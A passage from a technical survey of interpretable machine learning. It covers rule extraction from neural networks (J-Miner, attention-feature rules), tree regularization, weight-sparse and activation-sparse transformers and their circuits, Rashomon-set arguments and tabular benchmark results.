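To turn these sets into global rules, Cavalcante and Rocha replace the identity of each document with its distance. A condition then has the form "this word is in the explanation through a document one citation away". They train a decision tree on these conditions to predict the network's answers, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. They compared the result with LogicXGNN, an earlier method that builds rules from the shape of each node's neighbourhood and thresholds on the network's internal values:

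| Dataset | New method: fidelity | New method: rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity | LogicXGNN: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |

On the three real datasets, the new method produced far fewer rules and matched the network more often. The rules for Cora have about eight conditions each, and the ten rules that apply most widely cover 80% of the documents.

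The guarantee for individual documents does not extend to the global rules, which can be wrong. Their fidelity is also hard to interpret. A condition is true only if a word survived the removal procedure, and that procedure starts from the class the network predicted. The tree's inputs therefore contain information about the class it is supposed to predict. For the same reason, applying the rules to a new document requires first running the network on it.

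### Rules for attention features

Language models are too large for this kind of analysis, so some researchers extract rules for one component at a time. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) study attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier words. They use sparse autoencoders to express the network's internal values as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary, then look for rules that connect the features entering a head with those leaving it.

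The method calculates two scores from the weights. The attention score measures how strongly a feature at the current word draws attention to a feature at an earlier word. The value score measures how much the earlier feature raises or lowers an output feature. If both scores are positive, the method produces a rule for the output feature, such as "active if the current word is 'then' and 'If' appeared earlier".

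If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, the earlier word suppresses the output. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses unless the word "twitter" appears in the text. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature could easily miss this exception. Friedman and colleagues tested such exceptions by inserting the suppressing word into texts, and the feature's activity fell further with each copy they added. They also found features that depend on counts, such as one that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

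In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, about 100 if-then rules per feature were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since it compared the texts that activated a feature most with texts that did not activate it at all. That is also a lot of rules. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of the model's 144 heads, and describing just those features would take over a million rules.

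### How J-Miner builds its rules

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier's final decision rather than all its parts. The classifiers are small language models trained for tasks such as detecting spam or toxic comments. The method labels a model's internal states with words from the model's vocabulary, then fits a short rule to those words.

At each position in a text, every layer of the model holds a list of numbers, h. J-Miner converts it into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

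scores = U × Norm(J × h).

J is a fixed matrix for each layer, estimated from 1,000 passages of ordinary text, that approximates how a change in that layer affects the last one. Norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into scores for words. J-Miner then works like this:

1. At each position in the text and each of the chosen layers, keep the three highest-scoring words.
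2. Discard words from the instructions and the labels, such as "toxic" for the toxicity task, since they could give away the answer.
3. Make a yes-or-no variable for each remaining word. The variable "bad" is on if "bad" was among the top three anywhere in the text.
4. Discard variables that are on in fewer than 3% of texts, and rank the others by how much more often they are on for one predicted class than for the other.
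5. Keep the top variables, usually 16, and fit a rule that predicts the classifier's answers.

Suppose "click" is on for 70% of the messages that the classifier labels spam and 10% of the others, a gap of 60 percentage points. A rule that labels a message spam whenever "click" is on matches the classifier on 70% of the spam and 90% of the other messages, an average of 80%. The best such average for any single variable is 50% plus half the gap, so ranking variables by gap puts the best single variables first.

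The rule in step 5 is either a Boolean rule or a scorecard. A Boolean rule joins up to five conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A scorecard is a weighted sum like RuleFit's, but it adds up these variables instead of rules, and it predicts the positive class if the total is above zero.

For example, the classifier labels "the 1st twilight is soooo bad" negative. J-Miner finds "bad", "worse" and "amazing" among the internal words, with "amazing" at the position of "soooo". In the scorecard, the negative weights of "bad" and "worse" outweigh the positive weight of "amazing". The Boolean rule rejects the positive label because that label requires "bad" and "worse" to be off.

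### The number of variables a rule needs

Gao and colleagues compared J-Miner with scorecards based on 16 words that actually appear in the texts. All the figures are fidelity to the classifier on new texts:

| Task | One J-Miner variable | Boolean rule | 16-variable scorecard | 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
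| Formality | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Mean | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

A single variable works very well for spam but hardly at all for sarcasm, where always guessing the most common answer scores 54.8%. Raising the limit to 64 variables increases the sarcasm score to 82.8%. On four of the tasks, J-Miner also beat literal words for all six classifiers, which came from four model families, although no classifier had more than a few billion weights.

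Ranking variables one at a time might miss a smaller set that works better in combination, but finding the smallest set is NP-hard. Gao and colleagues prove this with a case in which the classifier labels one text negative and all the others positive, and no variable is on for the negative text. For every positive text, a perfect rule must use at least one variable that is on, since otherwise it couldn't distinguish that text from the negative one. Any set of variables that meets this condition also gives a perfect rule, which labels a text positive if any of them is on. Finding the smallest set therefore means covering all the positive texts with as few variables as possible, which is the NP-hard set cover problem.

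Testing every variable alone and every pair is still practical. To reach 90% fidelity on the texts used to build the rules, a scorecard needs one variable for spam, two for toxicity, three for formality and at least three for each of the other three tasks. On new texts, the best pairs averaged 82.1% fidelity and J-Miner's top two variables averaged 81.1%, so choosing two variables by the simple ranking loses little fidelity.

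### The classifier's errors and internal evidence

A rule can match a classifier's correct answers just by being good at the task, so matching its errors is a harder test. The classifiers made 281 errors on 3,300 test texts. J-Miner's scorecards reproduced 66.2% of these errors, compared with 50.9% for the scorecards based on literal words. The reported figures imply that J-Miner's scorecards agreed with the classifiers much more often, about 90% of the time, on the texts that the classifiers got right.

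Gao and colleagues then kept the same variables but fitted the weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's answers. These scorecards still reproduced 63.7% of the classifier's 281 errors, only seven fewer than before. Most of J-Miner's success in reproducing errors therefore comes from its variables rather than from fitting the weights to the classifier.

The variables contain much more than the words in the text. When a variable is on, its word appears in the text only about 10% of the time, and scorecards that ignored the cases where it does appear still had 88.6% fidelity. The internal states also don't seem to be just copies of a decision already made. For sentiment, film reviews and toxicity, variables from layer 14 alone gave 83% to 89% fidelity, while reading the label directly from that layer at the end of the prompt matched the final answer only 55% to 60% of the time.

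A variable's name is only a rough guide to what switches it on. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" was on at the words "dark" and "shameless". The matrix J makes the rules easier to read. On four tasks, 63 of the 64 selected variables had complete English words as names with J, compared with 24 without it. Leaving J out slightly raised mean fidelity, from 89.9% to 90.8%.

### Deleting words and running the rule alone

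To test whether the rules identify words that affect the classifier's output, Gao and colleagues took the variable with the largest effect on each scorecard's total and deleted the words where it was on. If the variable counted towards "toxic", for instance, the classifier's own score should move towards "non-toxic". In the comment with "dark" and "shameless", deleting both words changed the classifier's answer to non-toxic, while deleting two random words did not.

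Across the six tasks, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction in 61% of cases on average, compared with 48% for random deletions. The gain was clear on every task, so the rules point to relevant words, but the prediction was wrong in about two cases out of five. Deleting a word can also switch several variables at once, so the test doesn't isolate any one variable's effect.

Applying J-Miner's rules normally requires running the classifier, since the variables come from its internal states. Gao and colleagues trained a separate model with 33 million weights to predict the 16 variables from the text, and applied the unchanged scorecard to its predictions. Fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, even though the model got all 16 variables right for only 18% of texts. Its mistakes tended to push the total towards the classifier's answer. They corrected 7.0% of the scorecard's decisions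 and made another 4.8% disagree with the classifier.

Training this model to match the classifier's probabilities as well raised fidelity to 93.3%, but made its predictions of the classifier's internal variables less accurate overall. A model of the same size without any rule reached 92.8%, which was not significantly different on any task, so the scorecard did not reduce fidelity. For the "twilight" sentence, the first version of the separate model missed "amazing" and switched on seven extra negative variables. The scorecard still gave the right answer, but for different reasons from those found inside the classifier.

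## Training a neural network to be tree-like or sparsely connected

TREPAN, BETA and J-Miner all describe a network that has already been trained. A builder can instead change the training so that the finished network is easier to describe. Suppose two networks each classify 90% of a bank's applicants correctly. A decision tree with five questions reproduces nearly all of the first network's decisions, while the second needs a tree with 60. Ordinary training would rate the networks equally because it measures only error, but adding a penalty on complexity would favour the first.

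The case for this approach is that, as Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) note in *Beyond Sparsity*, deep networks often have many different settings of the weights with similar accuracy, and some of these may be much simpler than others. Rudin argues from a similar premise for replacing the network altogether, whereas a complexity penalty keeps the network and only pushes it to stay close to a small tree. The network can still depart from the tree for applicants whom the tree would get wrong. The builder controls how far it departs by changing the strength of the penalty, and can see how much accuracy is lost with each step towards simplicity.

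Training of this kind should also allow better descriptions than extracting them from an ordinary network. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, argue that an ordinary network is not trained to be simple, so any small tree fitted to it afterwards has to oversimplify. A simple and accurate network may still not exist for a particular task. The 2017 paper presents its existence as a hope, which only experiments can confirm.

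### A penalty on tree length

Wu and colleagues want a person to be able to work through a prediction by hand, so they penalise the number of questions this would take. Their method, tree regularization, minimises

error + λ × Ω(W),

where W is the full set of weights in the network and Ω(W) is the average path length of a decision tree that imitates it. They compute Ω(W) in three steps:

1. Run the training records through the network and turn its probabilities into yes-or-no answers.
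2. Fit a decision tree to those answers, and prune it using separate records.
3. Send the training records through the tree and take the mean number of questions per record.

They prefer path length to the number of nodes because a tree may need long branches for a few unusual cases and still be quick to use for the rest.

This penalty causes the same difficulty as DR-Net's on-off units. Most small changes to the weights leave the tree the same, so Ω(W) changes only in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training.

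Wu and colleagues solve this with a second, much smaller network, which takes the weights of the main network as its input and predicts the path length. They train it to minimise

(Ω(W₁) − Ω̂(W₁))² + (Ω(W₂) − Ω̂(W₂))² + …,

plus a small penalty on its own weights. W₁, W₂ and so on are weight settings whose true path length they have computed, and Ω̂ is the small network's prediction. This prediction changes smoothly with the weights, so it can stand in for Ω(W) during training. Suppose the current path length is 12, and the small network predicts that raising one weight slightly would bring it down to 11.8. With λ = 0.05, the penalty falls by 0.01, so training raises the weight unless this would increase the error by more than 0.01.

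The small network learns from examples of weight settings, but each step of the main training supplies only one, and the main network may have thousands of weights. Wu and colleagues therefore add random settings and settings from networks trained without the penalty. They also drop examples from early in training once the weights have changed substantially. With these steps, the method worked for networks with hundreds of units. It would be hard to apply to a model with billions of weights, because the small network takes every weight as an input.

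Tree regularization adds little training time. On a speech task, one pass through the data took 2,116 seconds with a penalty on squared weights and 3,977 seconds with tree regularization. But Wu and colleagues retrain the small network on only one pass in 25, so tree regularization averaged 2,191 seconds per pass.

To show how the penalty differs from L1, they trained a network on 500 points in a square, with a curved boundary between the two classes. Strong L1 and squared penalties made the network's boundary nearly straight and its accuracy poor. Tree regularization produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps. This boundary followed the curve better, and a tree can express it in a few questions.

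### Results on medical and speech data

The main test used hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each record had 35 vital signs and laboratory results. The network was recurrent, meaning it carried a summary of earlier hours forward to each new hour, and it predicted five outcomes, including death in hospital and the need for a ventilator.

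Wu and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At the same path length, tree regularization had a higher AUC than the L1 and squared penalties:

| Task | Average path length | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 2 to 10 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
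| Low count of immune cells in HIV patients | 10 to 15 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| HIV patients not taking their drugs regularly | 19 to 25 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Recognising speech sounds such as "b" and "g" | 20 to 30 | 0.05 to 0.1 |

The sepsis result is the most useful of these, because a doctor could answer two to ten questions at a bedside. Wu and colleagues consider trees with a path length of up to 25 small enough to work through by hand, but that limit seems high. Every method did badly at shorter path lengths for the patients who did not take their drugs regularly.

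Standalone trees, trained directly on the true outcomes, were noticeably less accurate than the tree-regularized networks at most short path lengths. But the tree-regularized results pair the network's AUC with the path length of the tree that imitates it, so they are weaker evidence against replacing the network with a tree than they appear. A hospital gets the higher AUC only if the network makes the predictions, which the tree describes imperfectly. A hospital that wanted to use a tree alone would need to compare the imitating tree with the standalone one.

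The trees matched their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. Fidelity was 81% for death in hospital, 88% for death within 90 days and 90% for ventilation. Rudin's objection therefore still applies to nearly one in five predictions of death in hospital. TREPAN had similar fidelity on networks not trained to be simple, although its tasks and networks were smaller. Overall fidelity can also hide poor agreement on rare outcomes.

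Wu and colleagues showed two of the sepsis trees to a specialist in treating the condition. He found the ventilation tree sensible because it used breathing rate, the oxygen supplied, and the patient's oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, all of which reflect how well a patient is breathing. The tree for death in hospital was odd because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with it, which led to hypotheses about factors missing from the data. However, fidelity was lowest for this outcome, so someone would have to check whether the pattern comes from the network or only from the tree.

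The trees were fairly stable when the penalty was strong. On an artificial task, seven of ten training runs from different starting weights produced trees with the same structure. The simplest tree for this task used three of the 14 features, and its rule was consistent with the one Wu and colleagues used to generate the labels.

They also combined the network with a hidden Markov model, which assigns each hour to one of a few states that a doctor can inspect. The network then only had to correct this simpler model's predictions. For ventilation, the combination reached an AUC of 0.88 with a path length of 28, while the network alone needed 60. However, the reader also has to understand the hidden Markov model, and the path length does not include that effort.

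One small tree may poorly describe a network that has to handle different groups of patients differently. Wu and colleagues (2019) let experts divide the inputs into regions, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and penalise the tree length separately in each, so a doctor knows which patients each tree covers. They report that this gave better predictions and simpler decision functions on the medical data than the other penalties they tried.

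### Keeping most connections at zero

A network that behaves like a small tree may still compute its answers in a very different way. Gao and colleagues aim to simplify the computation itself. In an ordinary, dense transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others and tends to respond to many unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. If each neuron has only a few inputs, storing a concept across many places becomes difficult, because every neuron that uses the concept needs a connection to each of those places.

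Gao and colleagues start with a dense model and gradually reduce the number of nonzero weights they keep after each training step, usually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if it grows larger than one of the kept weights. This method removes weights individually, wherever they are in the network, unlike a group penalty. They also limit how many neurons and other internal values can be active at once, usually to a quarter.

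One part of the model stays dense, a table of how likely each token (a word or piece of text) is to follow any other token. The table is easy to understand despite its size, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

### Isolating the circuit for one task

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read at once. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code, and looked for the part of the model that performs each task. They did this by keeping or removing nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's shared internal state. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

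They remove a node by mean ablation, which fixes its value at its average over the training text. Suppose a neuron's average is 0.3. After ablation it outputs 0.3 on every text, so it can no longer carry information about this particular text, but the layers that read from it still receive a typical value. The search for the circuit then works like this:

1. Give every node an on-off mask, with a learned number that decides whether it is on.
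2. Adjust these numbers to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for each node that is on. A switch has no useful slope, so training uses the same kind of workaround as DR-Net.
3. Keep the smallest number of nodes that reaches a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Before measuring the loss, they rescale the circuit's output scores, though they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Conversely, when they ablate only the circuit, the model does much worse at the task. The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary under mean ablation. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that such circuits may not reflect the model's true computation.

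### How a sparse model closes a string

A Python string has to close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it, so the model has to find the opening quote and copy its type. Gao and colleagues traced the whole circuit for this task. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges.

First, two neurons in an early layer process each token. One, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of opening quote. The other, the type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.

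Later, an attention head passes this information to the end of the text. An attention head multiplies a number at the current token, the query, by a number at each earlier token, the key. It gives more weight to tokens where the product is larger, then uses those weights to average a third number, the value, across the tokens. In this circuit, the query is effectively constant, the key comes from the quote detector, and the value comes from the type classifier.

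Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The attention weights are proportional to e⁵ ≈ 148 for the quote and e⁰ = 1 for each of the others, so the quote gets 148/157, or about 94% of the attention. If the string opened with a single quote, the value might be −1 there and 0 everywhere else. The head's output is then about −0.94, and the negative sign makes the model predict a single quote. With a double quote, the value is +1 and the output is about +0.94.

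This explanation of how the model performs the task is complete down to individual weights, but it doesn't cover everything the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels do. They have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses only nine of them. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning across all the training text, while others also respond to other things.

### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

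The most convincing circuit is the one for closing lists, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

The model counts open brackets by averaging over tokens, so the result shrinks as the list gets longer. Two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average, and adding one made the model close the list with two brackets. Both mistakes occurred in the full model, so they were not just a result of pruning. Dense models of similar ability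 also mistook long nested lists for flat ones, which suggests they may count brackets in a similar way.

This circuit was harder to isolate. Its main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues could only partly describe a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. They picked all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each task took a researcher about a day. OpenAI writes in its summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

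### Circuit size, capability and cost

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model with similar pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in ordinary training text. The sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks at any given level of accuracy. This is good evidence that weight sparsity separates simple behaviours from the rest of the network, at least for tasks as narrow as these.

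In a model of fixed total size, reducing the number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and easier to interpret but worsens predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improves both predictions and interpretability. A wider model has more possible connections to choose from, and each neuron uses fewer of them. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

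So a model should be large and very sparse if it is to be both capable and readable. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists interpretability beyond that scale as an open problem.

Compute is the other obstacle, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of comparable capability, for both training and use. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On one common chip, the circuits for this work perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The non-zero weights in a sparse model are scattered, so a program must either multiply many zeros or use the slower part of the chip.

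Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialized hardware could not close it, because wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space on the chip. They doubt that anyone will train a frontier model this way. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls the inefficiency "terrible" but defends weight sparsity as a straightforward way to be sure that a model's features really have few interactions.

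### Bridges to a dense model

Since dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with a series of bridges, one before each attention or neuron layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

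In addition to the usual training requirements, the translated values should be close to the real ones, and the two models should be interchangeable partway through. For example, if a text goes through the first two layers of the dense model, crosses a bridge, and finishes in the sparse model, the result should match the dense model's own prediction. The same holds for a text that starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

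To test the bridges, the researchers gave a small dense model a string that began with a double quote. They calculated how the value of the sparse model's quote-type channel would differ for a single quote, and sent that difference across the bridge into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

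These results are preliminary, and both tests used channels that Gao and colleagues chose by hand. They show that the bridge can convert a readable change in the sparse model into a corresponding change in the dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit to get from the changed value to its answer. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as text involving deception or refusals.

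### What individual weights do

A circuit explains how weights contribute to one chosen task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore look for descriptions of single weights that hold across the whole training distribution. For each weight, they use a language model to generate up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, each written as a small Python function. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

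To score a rule, they switch the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies, and compute

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off everywhere − normal loss).

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and switching the weight off raises it to 2.010. If keeping the weight on only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.001, recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9. They then keep the weight on only where the rule does not apply. If this gives a loss of 2.009, recovery is 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9, and a rule passes if it scores at least 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically, because a rule that always applies would otherwise recover the whole effect.

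A rule can pass by luck, especially if the weight has almost no effect. The strictest test therefore scores each rule on ten new samples of text and requires a reliably high average. The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed, all from the neuron layers of the models:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
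| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The relative gap between sparse and dense models grows as the test gets stricter. The choice of test also matters when comparing versions of this study. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the abstract listed for the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which matches the results of the test on one new sample.

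In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that strongly affected predictions passed the strictest test. Describing single weights can also be more precise than describing a whole neuron. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers in general, but its nine input weights have separate rules, including some for numbers with one, two or three digits.

Still, about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model have no rule that passes. Some of them may have a simple role that the rules cannot express, since a function that checks nearby words cannot easily test whether a phrase refers to a person. The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules. They varied by up to about 30 percentage points across four language models, although the order of the models being explained stayed the same. A rule predicts when a weight matters but not what it contributes,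 so even a perfect set of rules would not explain how the model combines its weights into an answer.

### Sparse attention in larger models

Later work has reached larger models by making only one part of them sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a finished model and train it further so that each attention head reads from fewer earlier tokens. They add a switch to every possible connection between two tokens, and then

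minimise the expected number of open connections, subject to loss ≤ τ,

where τ is a limit close to the original model's loss. Training adjusts the balance automatically. While the loss is below the limit, it puts more pressure on closing connections, and when the loss goes above the limit, it puts more weight on prediction.

In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the attention connections stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, 0.44% stayed open and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuits that account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on particular tasks. In the sparse models, these circuits had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components than in the original models.

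The method avoids most of the computation that weight-sparse training requires, because it doesn't train a new model from scratch. Information flow becomes much easier to see, but the weights and neuron layers stay dense, so what the neurons do with that information is as hard to follow as before.

### Fewer active neurons

Another option is to leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a value for each token. The paper tests whether the neurons are interpretable by having a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 new texts would activate it.

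The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, where chance is 50%. A dense model with equally many neurons scored 66.7%, so most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than the larger number of neurons. A circuit of eleven neurons was enough for the model to continue "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" at 95% of its usual probability. Korznikov and colleagues tried 15 other prompts and reached the same standard with at most 50 neurons for 14 of them. The median was 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains a single prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits have to work for every example of a task.

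Korznikov and colleagues also trained 35 versions of the model to measure what this kind of sparsity costs. The results fit the formula

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M measures the width of the neuron layers and K is the number of neurons active at once. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. That is a modest price compared with the cost of weight sparsity, but it comes from very small models and simple stories, and the formula may not hold for larger ones.

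### Small circuits in ordinary models

Special training may be less necessary than it seems. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small circuits in ordinary dense language models. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matches a verb to its subject, as in "the keys are". In another task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the separate steps, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

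Arora and colleagues find circuits in dense models without extra training, which weakens the claim that these circuits are hopelessly tangled. However, their circuits are less detailed than those found in sparse models. They identify which neurons matter, but each of those neurons is still densely connected. In the sparse model's circuit for closing strings, a reader can follow every weight from the opening quote to the answer.

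## Does choosing a sparse model cost accuracy?

Sparse transformers are more readable than dense ones but need far more compute to reach similar ability. For a table of loan applicants, a readable model might be no less accurate than an unreadable one. A list of three rules predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, and Rudin expects such results to be common. Her argument depends on how many different models fit the same data almost equally well.

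### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

R(F, θ) = all models f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ.

F is the class of models the builder is willing to consider, such as all trees with up to 20 questions. L(f) is the error of f on the training records, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest training error, and θ is a tolerance. If the best tree misclassifies 10% of a bank's past applications and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 11%.

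The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the Rashomon set. If F contains 100,000 trees and 1,000 of them misclassify at most 11% of the examples, the ratio is 1%.

### From noise to a simple model

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that noise explains why Rashomon ratios are often large for data on criminal justice, healthcare, lending and education. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in a class that perform nearly as well as the best one. Two loan applicants may have identical records, yet one repays and the other loses her job and defaults, so no model can predict both outcomes correctly from those records. A complex model can get a low training error by fitting such accidents, but it then does worse on new applicants. Model builders notice this when they test on held-out records, and they switch to a simpler class,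 such as shallower trees, which has a higher Rashomon ratio.

The next premise is that a large set probably contains a simple model. Suppose the simple models were a random sample of the 100,000 trees. With a ratio of 1%, the chance that 526 simple models all fall outside the set is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. With a ratio of 0.1%, it would take 5,156 simple models to make that chance equally small.

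Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample in practice, so they also prove a version without this assumption. It requires that every model in the set has a simple model within some distance δ of it, and that models close to each other have similar errors. Under these conditions, if k separate balls of radius δ fit inside the set, it contains at least k simple models. A larger set has room for more balls, so the guaranteed number of simple models is higher.

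The last step concerns new records. Suppose that at least one simple model has a true error, meaning its error over the whole population, within γ of the best complex model's. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, the best simple model on n training records satisfies

training error ≤ L* + γ + b√(ln(1/ε)/(2n)),

where L* is the true error of the best complex model and b is the largest possible error on one record. For example, let L* be 10%, γ one percentage point, b 1, n 10,000 and ε 0.05. The square-root term is then about 1.2 points, so the simple model's training error is at most 12.2%. Because there are relatively few simple models, the training error is also a fairly reliable guide to the error on new records.

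### Why a simple model may still not exist

Nobody can check the assumption about the population, because that would require knowing the error on every possible record. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge this, describing a large true Rashomon set as a certificate that nobody can measure in practice.

The simple models may also be much less accurate than the good ones. In the earlier example of the lamp with two switches, many networks can predict perfectly whether the lamp is on, but no model that adds up one effect per switch comes close. A tree with three questions is right every time, so whether a simple model is less accurate depends on which kind the builder wants.

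Too little noise is another problem. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) restates the argument with two explicit conditions. There must be enough noise to produce many good models, and the simple class must represent the complex one well enough. If the labels are nearly free of noise and the true pattern is complicated, a simpler model has to leave out part of the pattern that a complex model can learn in full.

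"Simple" in these theorems also means only that the model comes from a smaller or less flexible class. An ensemble of 500 shallow trees is simpler than one of 500 deep trees, but people can't read either. Even if a short rule list exists, people may not find it, because finding the best one can be NP-hard.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends running several different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, to help decide whether to search for a readable model. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the search is more likely to succeed. These standard algorithms run much faster than an exact search for a rule list, so the check adds little computing time.

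Semenova and colleagues also suggest a way to choose a model's size. On all 52 datasets they tried, moving to larger model classes, such as deeper trees, at first lowered the best training error while the Rashomon ratio grew or stayed about the same. Beyond some point, the error barely changed and the ratio fell. They recommend stopping near that point, which often gave good results on new data as well.

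### Benchmarks on tabular data

The theory doesn't determine how much accuracy a sparse model loses, so the loss has to be measured by experiment. TabArena, a current public benchmark with 38 classification and 13 regression datasets, compares readable and opaque models on tabular data. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A method wins a comparison if it has the higher AUC on a two-class task or the lower error on any other task. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a method rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of their comparisons, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

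Elo counts wins, however small the margin. TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", which is how much lower the best method's error is than the given method's, as a percentage averaged over the datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) prints the full leaderboard, with 99 entries:

| Method | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| RealMLP | neural network | 1,476 | 15.1% |
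| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | tree ensemble | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | linear | 988 | 33.8% |

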